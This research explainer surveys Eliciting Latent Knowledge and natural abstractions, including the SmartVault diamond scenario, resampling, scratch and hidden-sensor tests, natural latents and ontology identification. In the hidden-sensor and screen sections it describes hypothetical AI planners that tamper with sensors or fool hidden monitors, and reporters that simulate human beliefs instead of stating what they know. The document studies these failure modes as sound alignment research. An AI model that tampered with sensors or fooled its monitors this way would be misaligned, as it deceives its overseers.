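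A theorem about the diamond variable would still hold only if researchers had described the predictor correctly. Similarly, another commenter noted that mutual information helps engineers rule out every way of exploiting a leak they know about, but does not help them find one they have overlooked, such as the device's vibrations. Wentworth broadly agreed, and added that when a proven result turns out to be false, people discover an assumption nobody had questioned.

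The argument also assumes that a compact definition exists. One commenter suspected that human values, and even the right way of pointing to them, are messy. Wentworth answered that things tend to look messy until somebody finds the right concepts. As a student he had told his adviser that biology was too messy for some of their research goals, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. He would count it as evidence of real messiness if many capable people with strong incentives failed to find a definition. But he thinks few people have the necessary skill, so he doesn't treat past failures as strong evidence, which makes his view hard to test for now.

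More tentatively, he suggested that whatever lacks simple structure behaves like noise, which is easy to describe. This does little to solve ELK. A random encryption key has no structure, but nobody can read the message without it. A long, irregular translation between the predictor's variables and human concepts could be just as necessary.

### Waiting until a case needs a definition

Christiano and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis. They also worry about reporters that are accurate in training but wrong elsewhere, and think a good method could tolerate small errors, such as a few mistaken labels.

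Christiano and colleagues disagree with Wentworth about when to be exact. In their builder-breaker game, the breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies with one counterexample, and the builder adds detail only if that is difficult. As a safeguard, the breaker can be challenged to make a vague counterexample precise. If the breaker can't, they conclude that the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

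There is also a risk of defining the wrong thing. Counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, are on Wentworth's list of concepts that need true names. Christiano and colleagues needed them to protect people from subtle manipulation. They wanted to compare someone who has watched a manipulative advertisement with the versions of that person who would have watched other advertisements, which may require the AI to reason about what an adversary could have done instead. They had seen no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, and had no idea whether it would raise the same philosophical questions, so a definition written beforehand might have been no use to them.

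Wentworth thinks that true names "show up all over the place" and that researchers can therefore find one by comparing many instances of a concept. If he is right, a definition developed for one purpose should serve for others, so researchers risk little by starting early. Waiting makes more sense if different problems need different definitions.

### Demski's attempt to join the two methods

Abram Demski proposed a way to combine them in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). Deconfusion means reaching the point where one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* takes this definition from a 2018 update by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for theoretical work on AI alignment.

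Demski treats the builder and breaker as partners who are mapping out which plans could work. They begin informally, and if the breaker can raise only fiddly technical objections to a plan, it is plausible enough to be worth making more formal. The players also notice which words they keep using without being clear about them, such as "optimisation", "agent" and "beliefs", and these are the words to define. In ELK, "knowledge" is an obvious candidate, and Demski's L-knowledge was one attempt to define it.

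He also allows the builder to argue that a plan will probably work, whereas ARC requires it to work in the worst case. For example, a plan might depend on at least one coin landing heads. The breaker can always object that all the coins might land tails. With ten coins, the probability of this is about one in 1,000, which may be too high. With billions of coins, the probability is so low that the builder can ignore it.

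Demski wrote that Wentworth's account of true names "sounds like magic" and found it too restrictive, though not exactly wrong. His counterexample was the quantilizer, which takes the plans that a trusted source, such as a person, might propose and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, rather than choosing the highest-scoring plan. If a fraction p of the source's plans would be catastrophic, the probability of choosing one is at most p/q. For example, if one plan in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

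The guarantee gets weaker as q gets smaller, and it is worthless once q is as small as p. A quantilizer therefore fails under too much optimisation, but the theory specifies how much is too much. The theory also works without a definition of "catastrophe". Similarly, researchers might protect the diamond by defining how hard the planner may search, without defining "diamond". But the planner would then rarely choose plans that people are very unlikely to propose, and finding such plans was the reason for using an AI in the SmartVault.

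The commenter TurnTrout objected that the builder-breaker game leads researchers to plan around speculative dangers until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted set of solutions. For example, if developers reward an AI for approaching diamonds, the breaker will say that the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead. TurnTrout would rather find out which training conditions make that happen, partly by experimenting on existing networks. Demski replied that the builder can test an assumption experimentally, but he doubted that results from current networks would carry over with high confidence to much more capable ones.

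In the same exchange, Demski guessed that shaping neural networks in the right way would require loss functions that depend on their internal workings as well as their outputs. Using such loss functions doesn't necessarily require defining the network's concepts first. For example, ARC's penalties on complexity and computation time depend on what happens inside a reporter, but none of them includes a definition of a diamond.

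## How would natural abstractions reveal what a predictor expects?

In February 2022 Wentworth sketched how someone might use natural abstractions to check what the SmartVault's predictor expects. The method was not yet usable, because nobody could compute a trained predictor's abstractions directly.

The sketch ignores how the predictor works inside and treats it as a probability distribution:

P[Observations | Actions]

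For any sequence of actions, this distribution assigns a probability to every possible set of camera frames in the episode. These probabilities are the predictor's forecasts, accurate or not, so the abstractions in the distribution are the ones implicit in those forecasts. ARC's reporter reads the predictor's internal variables, but Wentworth's method needs only forecasts, including forecasts of some frames given others, so nobody has to interpret a neural network. But anything that doesn't affect the forecasts is hard to find this way.

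Call the frames X₁ to Xₙ. Wentworth looks for a summary F(X) that contains much less information than the frames but accounts for almost everything that distant frames have in common. Given F, most pairs of frames should be nearly independent:

P[Xᵢ, Xⱼ | F] ≈ P[Xᵢ | F] × P[Xⱼ | F]

Suppose the diamond has a small chip. A predictor that sees the chip in frame 10 will also expect it in frame 500, so F has to include the chip. A moth that crosses the camera's view in frames 192 and 193 connects only those two frames, so F can leave it out.

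### Finding the summary by resampling

Wentworth had described a way to find F in a slightly earlier post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. Applied to the vault, it has four steps:

1. Draw a full set of frames from the predictor's distribution.
2. Pick one frame at random and delete it.
3. Draw a replacement from the predictor's distribution, given all the other frames.
4. Repeat this many times, then check what the current frames still reveal about the original ones.

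The chip survives because hundreds of other frames still show it whenever one frame is missing. The moth soon disappears because only one other frame shows it, and each new draw may leave it out.

Wentworth's simplest example has two variables, a coin flip and a written record of the result. If the record is always right, resampling never changes anything, because each variable determines the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, the coin matches its original value 82% of the time after one round, in which the process resamples each variable once. After five rounds it matches about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Only information that every step preserves perfectly survives indefinite resampling.

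Few things in a video are perfectly preserved, so in practice F consists of whatever fades slowly. For example, 10,000 measurements of a stick might each have a typical error of 1 mm. The process alternates between redrawing the stick's length given the measurements and redrawing the measurements given the length. Each step moves the estimate of the length by about 1/√10,000 mm, or 0.01 mm, in a random direction. The estimate drifts by about 0.1 mm after 100 steps and by about 1 mm after 10,000. The individual measurement errors disappear the first time the process redraws the measurements.

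Wentworth's main theorem about resampling assumes that each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, like adjacent pieces of metal in a gear. It concludes that variables far enough apart are independent given everything that resampling conserves. Any piece of the gear can be surrounded by many nested layers, and information from that piece must pass through every layer to reach distant parts. Some of that information is lost along the way unless every layer determines it exactly. Resampling conserves information that every layer determines exactly, because whenever one layer changes, the others restore it. In the gear, this information is the speed of rotation, while the rattling of individual atoms doesn't travel far.

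Wentworth was aiming for the rigour of a physicist's argument and expected subtle errors in how he handled infinite limits. A commenter noted that the theorem assumes F and does not show that a small F exists in any realistic case. Wentworth also thought his methods were still too slow for large models, where he expected to find interesting abstractions.

### The diamond and the screen

Several abstractions correspond to what people call "the diamond". One is its appearance, meaning its shape and how it reflects light. Someone who sees the diamond in one frame can guess fairly well how it will look in others.

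The diamond's position and orientation at each moment are another example. Once the predictor has these, along with the diamond's appearance and the lighting, it can predict the pixels for one facet with almost no information from the pixels for the others.

The way the diamond moves is an abstraction at a higher level. If it moves at a steady speed, its position x in three successive frames follows a simple rule:

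xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

If a diamond is at 10 cm in one frame and 20 cm in the next, it will be at 30 cm in the frame after that. One could estimate the same rule from any three successive frames, so the rule is redundant in the same way as the chip.

Suppose the predictor expects a thief to put a screen in front of the camera halfway through the episode. If the picture on the screen is imperfect, the early frames would be consistent with one another, and so would the late frames, but the two groups would differ in detail. A chip in the diamond in the early frames would no longer be evidence about the late ones. The real diamond and the simulated one would then be separate abstractions, although a viewer might not notice the difference.

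### A test with a scratch

Wentworth turned this idea into a test in a companion post, *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*. The test relies on a small flaw in the diamond that the thief may not know about.

Suppose that, before seeing any footage, the predictor gives a 50% chance that the diamond has a scratch. Let E record whether the early frames show a scratch and L whether the late frames do. If the camera is still filming the real diamond, L matches E 99% of the time. The information they share is the uncertainty about L minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing E:

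I(E;L) = H(L) − H(L|E)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(L) is 1 bit, because L is as likely to show a scratch as not. The remaining uncertainty is

H(L|E) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

so the early and late frames share about 0.92 bits. The table compares this with two kinds of fake.

| What the late frames will show | Scratch early and late | Scratch early only | Scratch late only | No scratch | Shared information |
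|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real diamond | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.92 bits |
| A flawless fake on a screen | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A perfect copy on a screen | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.92 bits |

The flawless fake looks the same whether or not the real diamond has a scratch, so the late frames carry no information about the early ones. With a randomly scratched fake, the late frames would also share 0 bits with the early ones. The owner could reject any plan for which the shared information falls close to zero, without knowing how the thief would make the swap.

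The predictor may also be unsure whether the diamond is real. If it gives the real diamond and the flawless fake equal probability, the shared information is about 0.29 bits, so the owner needs to choose a threshold below which to suspect a fake. More flaws make the test more sensitive. Ten independent scratches of this kind would give about 9.2 bits of shared information in total, and a fake that reproduced only nine of them would give 8.3. But a low figure doesn't prove there is a fake, because the shared information would also fall to zero if the lights went out.

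The test fails for the perfect copy, which produces the same probabilities as the real diamond. A thief could make one by pointing a second camera at the real diamond and showing its picture on the screen, even while carrying the diamond away. No other statistic of the early and late frames could distinguish the copy from the diamond, because the two distributions are identical.

### Hidden sensors and better-informed thieves

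The same companion post proposes comparing the vault's ordinary sensors with others that play no part in choosing a plan. The predictor forecasts all the sensors, but the planner chooses its actions by looking only at the ordinary ones:

A* = argmax over A of E[u(later ordinary readings) | do(A), earlier ordinary readings]

The score u measures how good the later readings look, and do(A) means the vault carries out the actions A. Faking the hidden sensors' readings doesn't raise the score, because the score doesn't include them. The planner therefore won't fake them if doing so takes any effort it could use to make the ordinary readings look better. A mismatch between the two sets of forecasts is then evidence of tampering.

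In the Alignment Research Center's post of counterexamples, Christiano objects that a trained reporter would learn to predict the hidden sensors too. Wentworth avoids this objection because he trains no reporter. He thinks training a reporter to answer honestly in ordinary language is as hard as training any system to answer questions honestly, and he doubts that access to the predictor's computation makes it much easier. His method relies on the planner being indifferent to the hidden sensors.

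A planner indifferent to hidden sensors can still fool them by accident, as commenters pointed out. Suppose it takes one unit of effort to put a screen in front of a camera and five to make a convincing fake diamond. With one ordinary camera, the planner uses a screen, and a hidden camera elsewhere in the room reveals the trick. With eight ordinary cameras, a fake takes less effort than eight screens, so the planner makes the fake, which also fools every hidden camera. Adding ordinary cameras can therefore make the hidden ones less useful. Hidden sensors work best if they measure something quite different, such as weight, which is hard to fake separately.

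The test also loses its value if developers keep redesigning the system until the alarm stops, because they may select a system that tampers with every sensor. Wentworth agreed with a commenter who described the method as a single-use way to find out that one has failed to solve ELK.

A thief is a greater threat than the planner because a thief may want to deceive the owner. Wentworth considers several cases:

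- **The thief doesn't know every detail of the diamond.** The scratch test can reveal the swap.
- **The screen was there before the episode began.** No sensor has ever recorded the real diamond, so there is nothing to compare the picture with. Wentworth thinks this case is impossible to solve even in principle.
- **The thief can run the owner's AI system.** The thief can check whether the reporter predicts a theft and then do the opposite. Wentworth suggests assuming that thieves have no such access, though he would not accept that assumption for the alignment problem as a whole.
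- **The thief has the real diamond but not the AI system.** The thief can make a perfect copy. Wentworth had no solution but expected one to exist.

In the last case, his hope depends on the planned actions. A plan that leaves the doors unlocked makes theft more likely than one that locks them, even if the forecast footage is identical. A method would have to recover that difference in likelihood from the predictor without relying on differences in the footage.

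### Facts that the predictor never computes

Once a screen fills the view, an efficient predictor may never compute whether the theft happens, because its forecast no longer depends on the answer. Wentworth called this the fundamental barrier to questions about what happens off-screen.

He replies that the predictor's abstractions may include general rules about how things move. Someone could extract those rules and continue the calculation where the predictor stopped. Suppose the last visible frames show a trolley carrying the diamond towards the door at 10 cm per frame. Applying the rule for steady motion 40 more times would put the diamond four metres further on, probably outside the room. Predicting a realistic theft would also require rules about locks, doors and thieves, and people would have to combine them all correctly.

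Wentworth acknowledged that this looks more like extracting the predictor's model of the world and drawing new conclusions from it than like extracting the predictor's knowledge. If it worked, it would answer some questions that narrow elicitation leaves out, since ARC requires an honest answer only when the model already knows it. It could also take a lot of work, because somebody would have to do the reasoning that the predictor had not done.

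*Is ELK enough?*, which grew out of joint work with Wentworth, describes a related problem. A plan might build a second AI that could later feed every sensor the readings it would have shown anyway. The forecast is the same whether or not the second AI does this, so a lazy predictor need not find out whether it will. The owner could instead ask whether the plan builds an AI capable of tampering. But another plan might make that question irrelevant to the forecast too, and the owner would need yet another question. For this kind of predictor, even a complete solution to ELK might not expose the danger.

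### One summary for the whole room

The other main barrier in Wentworth's sketch is that resampling would produce a single summary, F(X), of everything that many frames have in common, including the diamond, the wall and the lighting. It would not show which part of F(X) describes the diamond, or separate the diamond's shape from its position.

Wentworth thought that other changes could easily spoil an attempt to detect a simulated diamond by counting the possible values of F. For example, if F records ten independent features with two possible values each, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible values. Adding a second diamond that may or may not have its own scratch would double this to 2,048, but so would adding a lamp that may be on or off.

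He expected to separate the features by resampling some variables more often than others. If the process resamples the diamond's pixels more often than the rest, information about the diamond will fade faster than information about the wall. This works only because those pixels hold most of the information about the diamond, so resampling every odd-numbered pixel more often would not isolate any one object. Someone who didn't know which pixels showed the diamond would have to try many resampling patterns and see which pieces of information fade together.

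Wentworth had not worked out the mathematics and suspected he might need a different formulation of abstractions. Natural latents, a later formulation, start from particular parts of the world rather than from everything at once.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent in relation to two or more observables, such as two groups of video frames. For observables X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ must meet two conditions to be natural.

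**Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common:

I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) = 0

**Redundancy.** Either observable is enough to determine Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The temperature of a gas is the standard example of a natural abstraction. Separate regions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured in any one of them. Given the temperature, the exact motions of particles in one region provide almost no further information about those in another.

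A complete record of X₁ would satisfy mediation, because knowing it leaves nothing in X₁ uncertain, but it would usually fail redundancy, because X₂ doesn't determine all of it. A variable that is always zero would satisfy redundancy but explain none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ both determine some common value and are otherwise unrelated. Real examples are usually approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell allow both conditions to have small errors, measured in bits. Similarly, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* counts Y as approximately determined by X if the entropy of Y given X is close to zero.

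The scratch meets both conditions approximately. Let Λ record whether the early frames E show a scratch. E determines Λ exactly, and the late frames L leave about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Given Λ, E adds nothing to a forecast of L. But the same holds for the perfect copy on the screen. The natural latent is the pattern of the scratch, which connects the early and late frames but doesn't reveal whether the late pattern comes from a diamond or a screen.

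### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to study translation between two agents with different concepts. For ELK, take the agents to be a person, with latent variable Λₕ, and the predictor, with latent variable Λₚ. The basic theorem makes three assumptions:

- The person and the predictor assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
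- The predictor's latent satisfies mediation, so it explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common.
- The person's latent satisfies redundancy, so either observable alone determines it.

It follows that Λₕ is a function of Λₚ, so anyone who knew the value of the predictor's latent and the rule for translating it could work out the value of the person's latent.

When the conditions hold exactly, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once the value of Λₚ is fixed. By redundancy, one can calculate Λₕ from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies, so each value of Λₚ allows only one value of Λₕ.

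Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the person's latent satisfies mediation, and the person wants a guarantee that it is a function of the predictor's latent, whatever latent the predictor uses. The predictor might use X₁ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation, so X₁ must determine the person's latent. The same argument applies to X₂, so the person's latent must also satisfy redundancy, which makes it natural. If the predictor's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

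In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about the person's latent has a limit:

H(Λₕ | Λₚ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the error in the predictor's mediation condition and ε_red is the error in the person's redundancy condition. Small errors in the assumptions therefore lead to only a small error in the conclusion. If the entropy is h bits, the best guess is wrong in at most a fraction h/2 of cases, so an entropy of 0.1 bits would allow an error rate of up to 5%.

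The theorem assumes equal probabilities, which limits its use for ELK. The SmartVault's predictor is useful because it expects things that people don't. If it expects a flawless fake, it assigns different probabilities to the early and late frames than a person who expects the real diamond, so the theorem doesn't apply to those frames. If it expects a perfect copy, its probabilities can match the person's, but the latent that translates is again only the pattern of the scratch.

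Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observables. A person and a predictor who disagreed about the camera might still agree about what two separate inspections of the pedestal would find. The theorem could then guarantee that the diamond's presence was a function of the predictor's latents, if those latents explained how the two inspections were related. But it guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

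### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ is the last 500. Before the first flip, all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

Let the predictor's latent be the coin's bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. Let the person's latent be whichever side came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines this exactly, and the same side usually comes up more often in the second batch. For example, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time will produce 350 heads in each batch, give or take about ten. The majority side is likely to differ between the batches only if the coin is nearly fair.

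Seeing the second batch leaves an average of about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, taken over all possible biases. The theorem limits the uncertainty left after learning the bias to at most twice that, about 0.16 bits. The actual figure is about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through the same example with batches of 1,000, where the redundancy error is 0.058 bits and the limit is about 0.12.

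The translation works in only one direction. Knowing the bias is almost enough to work out the majority, but knowing that most flips were heads doesn't distinguish a bias of 60% from one of 90%. The majority satisfies redundancy but not mediation, since the two batches still share a lot of information once we know the majority.

The bias is a better candidate for a natural latent because each batch reveals it to within about two percentage points, though no finite batch can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes redundancy easier to satisfy, but the two batches then still share a little information about where the bias lies within the rounded interval. Choosing a natural latent can therefore mean compromising between the two conditions.

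The limit on the error also depends on how the observations are grouped. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a biased die, where the limit is poor if each roll counts as a separate observable, because a single roll provides very little information about the bias. Grouping the rolls into batches of 500 helps because each batch provides much more.

### A failed proof and its replacement

In Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work, the redundancy condition required only that each observable alone reveal as much about the latent as both together. Latents that meet this condition are called "stochastic". Latents that each observable alone determines completely are called "deterministic". The 2025 paper uses deterministic latents because stochastic ones gave less satisfactory guarantees about translation.

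Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors larger by at most a constant factor C. Researchers could then look for stochastic latents, which are the weaker kind, and still get the better guarantee that deterministic ones provide. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own that August, with C = 9. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, and nobody could repair it. The translation theorem did not depend on this result.

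About a year later, Lorell used large language models to produce a new proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The proof covers two observables with finitely many possible values and originally had C = 1,771. With that constant, stochastic errors totalling 0.01 bits guarantee only that the deterministic errors total at most 17.7 bits, which is useless in most cases. Other contributors, also using language models, soon reduced C to below 7, which lowers that limit to 0.07 bits. A separate computer-assisted proof indicates that C must be greater than 2.

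These results strengthen the theory of natural latents, but they do not show how to find one inside a trained model. Lorell still hoped for a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent. One person who helped improve the result enjoyed the challenge but did not think it especially important to the wider research programme.

### Choosing what to compare

Natural latents partly separate the diamond from the wall. Comparing several patches of the diamond should reveal its position and orientation, while comparing patches of the wall should reveal the wall's colour. Each choice of observables can have its own latent, so this information need not all be combined in one summary.

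But someone has to choose the observables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and their theorem applies to any division they choose. Comparing a patch of the diamond with a patch of the wall might reveal only the lighting. A person can choose sensible observables for a familiar object in plain view, but choosing ones that would isolate an unfamiliar method of tampering is harder.

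Another proposal compares several complete world models, with the aim of deriving the parts of the world from the models instead of choosing them in advance. Researchers would look for the shortest way to describe all the models together as a network of smaller computations. If two models can use the same computation for "strawberry" and differ only in how they use its output, that computation is a candidate for a common concept. Finding the shortest description of even one large model is impractical, so the proposal defines what to look for but does not yet provide a way to separate the diamond from everything else in a trained predictor.

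## Would finding a model's natural abstractions be enough?

Suppose that Wentworth's programme succeeds, and a tool can list the natural abstractions in the SmartVault's predictor and give the value of each one in any episode. The owner could use the list to learn whether a plan leaves the diamond on its pedestal only if it contains a variable for the diamond, the owner can recognise that variable, and the variable still tracks the diamond when the footage is misleading.

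Perfect copies and off-screen events already cause problems for methods that use only forecasts, so we will assume that the tool can also read the predictor's internal variables.

### Choosing between the diamond and beliefs about it

To forecast what happens around a vault, a predictor also has to predict people. If viewers think the diamond is gone, guards run in, the owner phones the insurer and the police arrive. Viewers' beliefs therefore affect many distant things, which is what makes something a natural abstraction.

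Suppose the predictor forecasts one of three outcomes. Two people will later inspect the pedestal, and two viewers will write down what they think happened.

| Outcome | Probability | Both inspections | Both viewers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 50% | Diamond present | Diamond present |
| Theft in plain view | 25% | Diamond missing | Diamond missing |
| Theft behind a flawless screen | 25% | Diamond missing | Diamond present |

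If the tool compares the two inspections, the natural latent is whether the diamond is there. Either inspection reveals this, and it explains everything the inspections have in common. If the tool compares the two accounts, the natural latent is what viewers believe, which meets both conditions just as exactly.

Comparing one inspection with one account gives neither. Write T for the diamond's presence and B for the viewers' belief. The two share some information:

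I(T;B) = H(B) − H(B|T) ≈ 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits

But the only variable that each of them determines on its own is a constant, which explains none of the 0.31 bits, so no exact natural latent exists for that pair.

The mathematics therefore finds both variables without favouring either, and labels from episodes without a hidden theft fit both equally well.

The owner could compare inspections instead of accounts, which works as long as the inspections depend on the diamond. In ARC's worst case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. The latent behind two inspections forged this way is whatever content the system selected for them.

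A better reply is that the list may be short. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, breaks the natural abstraction hypothesis into several claims, including that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind could track a gear's speed v and temperature q separately, or it could track any mixture av + bq, but the claim is that most minds use the separate quantities. If that is right, the owner would have only a few candidates, and one reliable test case might eliminate the viewers' belief. ARC's trusted operator could supply that case by secretly swapping the diamond and labelling the episode truthfully.

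ARC's breaker responded to the trusted operator by proposing a reporter that makes the best possible inference from human concepts and so checks for all hundred camera flaws. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect that the predictor doesn't already have a variable for this inference, because no actual person reasons that thoroughly and so nothing else in the world depends on the result. Looking for natural abstractions would then have an advantage over training on labels alone, which could still build the bad reporter from scratch. The advantage would shrink if people used a capable AI that reasons with human concepts to watch the vault, because guards and insurers would then act on its conclusions.

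The owner could also change a variable inside the predictor and see which forecasts change. Changing the variable for the viewers' belief should affect the predicted phone calls but not the predicted weight on the pedestal. This test relies on cause and effect, which the mediation and redundancy conditions leave out. Finding the abstractions would make the choice much easier, but the owner would still need some rule for making it.

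### When the person and the predictor disagree

A person who doesn't suspect a screen would assign almost no probability to the hidden theft. The person and the predictor would then disagree about the inspections as well as the footage, but Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires them to agree.

One way round this is to establish the translation on ordinary episodes, where the person and the predictor agree, and then apply it to the unusual plan. An exact translation would carry over to anything that has some probability of happening in an ordinary episode. An approximate one may not. If the translation is wrong in at most a fraction δ of ordinary episodes, and a certain kind of case makes up a fraction p of them, then:

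error rate within that kind of case ≤ δ/p

Suppose δ is 0.1%, so the translation is right at least 999 times in 1,000.

| How common the case is | Highest possible error rate within it |
|---|---|
| 10% of episodes | 1% |
| 1% of episodes | 10% |
| 0.2% of episodes | 50% |
| 0.1% of episodes or fewer | 100% |

A planner that searches for good-looking footage may well end up in the bottom row. Tampering that exploits an unknown fact about transistors might never occur in an ordinary episode, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

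The translation could still work under strange plans. If the predictor tracks the diamond by the same mechanism in every episode, a translation that reads this mechanism should stay accurate. But someone would have to establish separately that the predictor does this.

### Computation that nobody recognises

Both of these problems assume that the list includes a variable for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues thought it was not very likely that the model's concepts would differ from ours in a simple way, such as using atoms in place of solid objects. They worried more about computation that people would not recognise as abstractions at all. Asking the model to explain itself might not help, because it would be unclear whether it was describing its own beliefs or only predicting what a person would say.

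Many researchers are trying to identify the ontologies of neural networks, but the LessWrong post *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* questions whether there is a compelling case for expecting ontologies to emerge in them at all.

One answer is that ELK already assumes some overlap between human and machine concepts. ARC's clearest counterexamples involve a predictor with a feature that reliably tracks the diamond and helps it forecast well. If nothing in the predictor tracks the diamond, it has no latent knowledge of the diamond's location to elicit. So the diamond must in some sense be a natural abstraction for the predictor as well as for people. Without that overlap, nothing recognisable to people would distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, and people could define the right reporter only if they already understood everything the predictor did. If that is right, every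 approach to ELK, including ARC's, fails when human and machine concepts barely overlap.

The phrase "in some sense" is the weak point. Suppose two offices both know which port a ship is in. One follows the ship by radar and can predict its next position from its last, because ships move continuously. The other never sees the ship and works out its location from timetables, cargo contracts and the crew's messages. The second office has no variable that moves smoothly across a map, so a tool that looked for one there would find nothing.

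A predictor might similarly track the diamond with 10,000 separate rules, each suited to one kind of episode. Or it might track individual atoms and never use the concept of a stable clump, even if that concept would reduce the computation needed. Either predictor could have latent knowledge of the diamond's location without having a single variable that a person could label "diamond". ELK therefore needs a weaker overlap than the one that would make the diamond easy to find in the model.

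**Encoding.** The theory of natural abstractions concerns which information a system contains, not how the system stores it. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the gap with a one-way permutation, a function f that rearranges the possible values of X so that Y = f(X) is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If X is a random string of 256 bits, then:

I(X;Y) = H(X) = 256 bits

Y determines X completely in the information-theoretic sense, but in practice someone who has only Y learns almost nothing about X. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee has the same limitation. H(Λₕ | Λₚ) can be zero, meaning that the person's latent is a function of the predictor's, even if nobody could compute that function.

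A network probably won't encrypt a concept it needs to use, but it might store the concept in a way that takes a very long program to decode. This is ARC's concern about complicated direct translators. Wentworth accepted the criticism and told the critics that representation had become his main focus.

LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes a related difficulty using an imagined agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make diamonds. "Diamond" is about as easy to define exactly as any goal could be, but an exact definition doesn't locate the concept inside another mind. The entry therefore expects the programmer to have trouble writing something that measures the amount of diamond in the agent's model of the world.

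**Choice of variables.** What counts as redundant also depends on how one describes the system. Chan, Lang and Jenner use two particles as an example. In a version with numbers, the particles' midpoint m is 10 or −10 and their offset d from it is 1 or −1, with each combination equally likely. The particles are then at m + d and m − d. Each position determines the other (if the first particle is at 11, the second must be at 9), so the two positions share 2 bits of information. But m and d describe the same system and share no information. A tool would therefore find an abstraction if it compared the positions, but not if it compared m with d.

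Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which is a strong reason to describe the world in terms of small neighbouring regions. One of the critics answered that physicists often reasonably describe many particles by their common centre and their distances from it, which isn't a local description. Wentworth's reply also applies less well inside a neural network, whose internal variables don't correspond to places in the world.

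### Predictors that learn and search

A predictor might do more than apply a fixed model of the world. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen, which they group under learned optimisation. The predictor could learn during an episode to build faster models of important parts of the world, or it could reason with goal-directed heuristics. It could also contain parts that compete with one another, or adopt ways of thinking it observes in its surroundings.

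A list of abstractions compiled after training could go out of date if the predictor can still form new ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of someone who has never seen snow and has no concept of it, but would acquire the concept from very few examples. A predictor that can learn in the same way might form the concept it needs to understand a theft while the theft is happening, so the owner would have to keep running the tool that identifies abstractions.

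A learned process is harder to deal with when it is a capable agent with its own goals. Christiano became interested in ontology identification by thinking about the case where gradient descent produces such an agent. He considered learning what the agent knows without using the agent itself. But suppose the agent cares about something that is simple in its own model, such as certain observations. People who acquired that model still couldn't tell whether the agent's actions were dangerous, because they wouldn't know how the model related to anything they cared about.

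Natural abstractions could supply that missing link, but the rest of the plan would still rely on imitative generalisation and on applying ELK again to the learned process. Christiano and colleagues call the plan only a rough hope.

A proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis might reply that it should apply to the inner process too. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth expects convergence among "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", and an optimiser that arises during training might well be such a system. But to read the optimiser's concepts, someone would first have to find it and separate it from the rest of the network, and the theory of natural latents does not explain how to do that.

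ARC remarked that ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Christiano and colleagues thought they couldn't judge their ideas about learned optimisers until they understood ontology identification better. They saw the two problems as overlapping types of counterexample, and were sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to work on the other, since work on each might leave out the hard part. The percentages reflect this uncertainty and don't measure how much natural abstractions would contribute. Even if the higher figure were right, solving ontology identification would leave half of the remaining difficulty.

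### A bet against the worst case

ELK might be possible for the predictors people build even if it is impossible for some conceivable ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis is one reason to hope so. ARC's complexity penalty failed because the direct translator could keep growing with the predictor. Suppose instead that the predictor's concepts stay close to human ones and translation always takes about 10 million bits. However large the predictor became, the direct translator would then be 100 times shorter than the 1-billion-bit human simulator in the earlier example, so the penalty would select it.

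On this reading, the hypothesis implies that ARC's worst case won't happen, rather than solving it. Christiano and colleagues describe similarly optimistic people, who expect ELK to be easy even for very intelligent systems and think the ontology identification counterexample will never really come up. ARC didn't want to rely on that optimism.

Language models are a favourable case for the idea that models learn human concepts. Human language expresses these concepts, so learning them helps a model predict text. But a model can learn to predict how people use a word without using the same concept in the rest of its computation.

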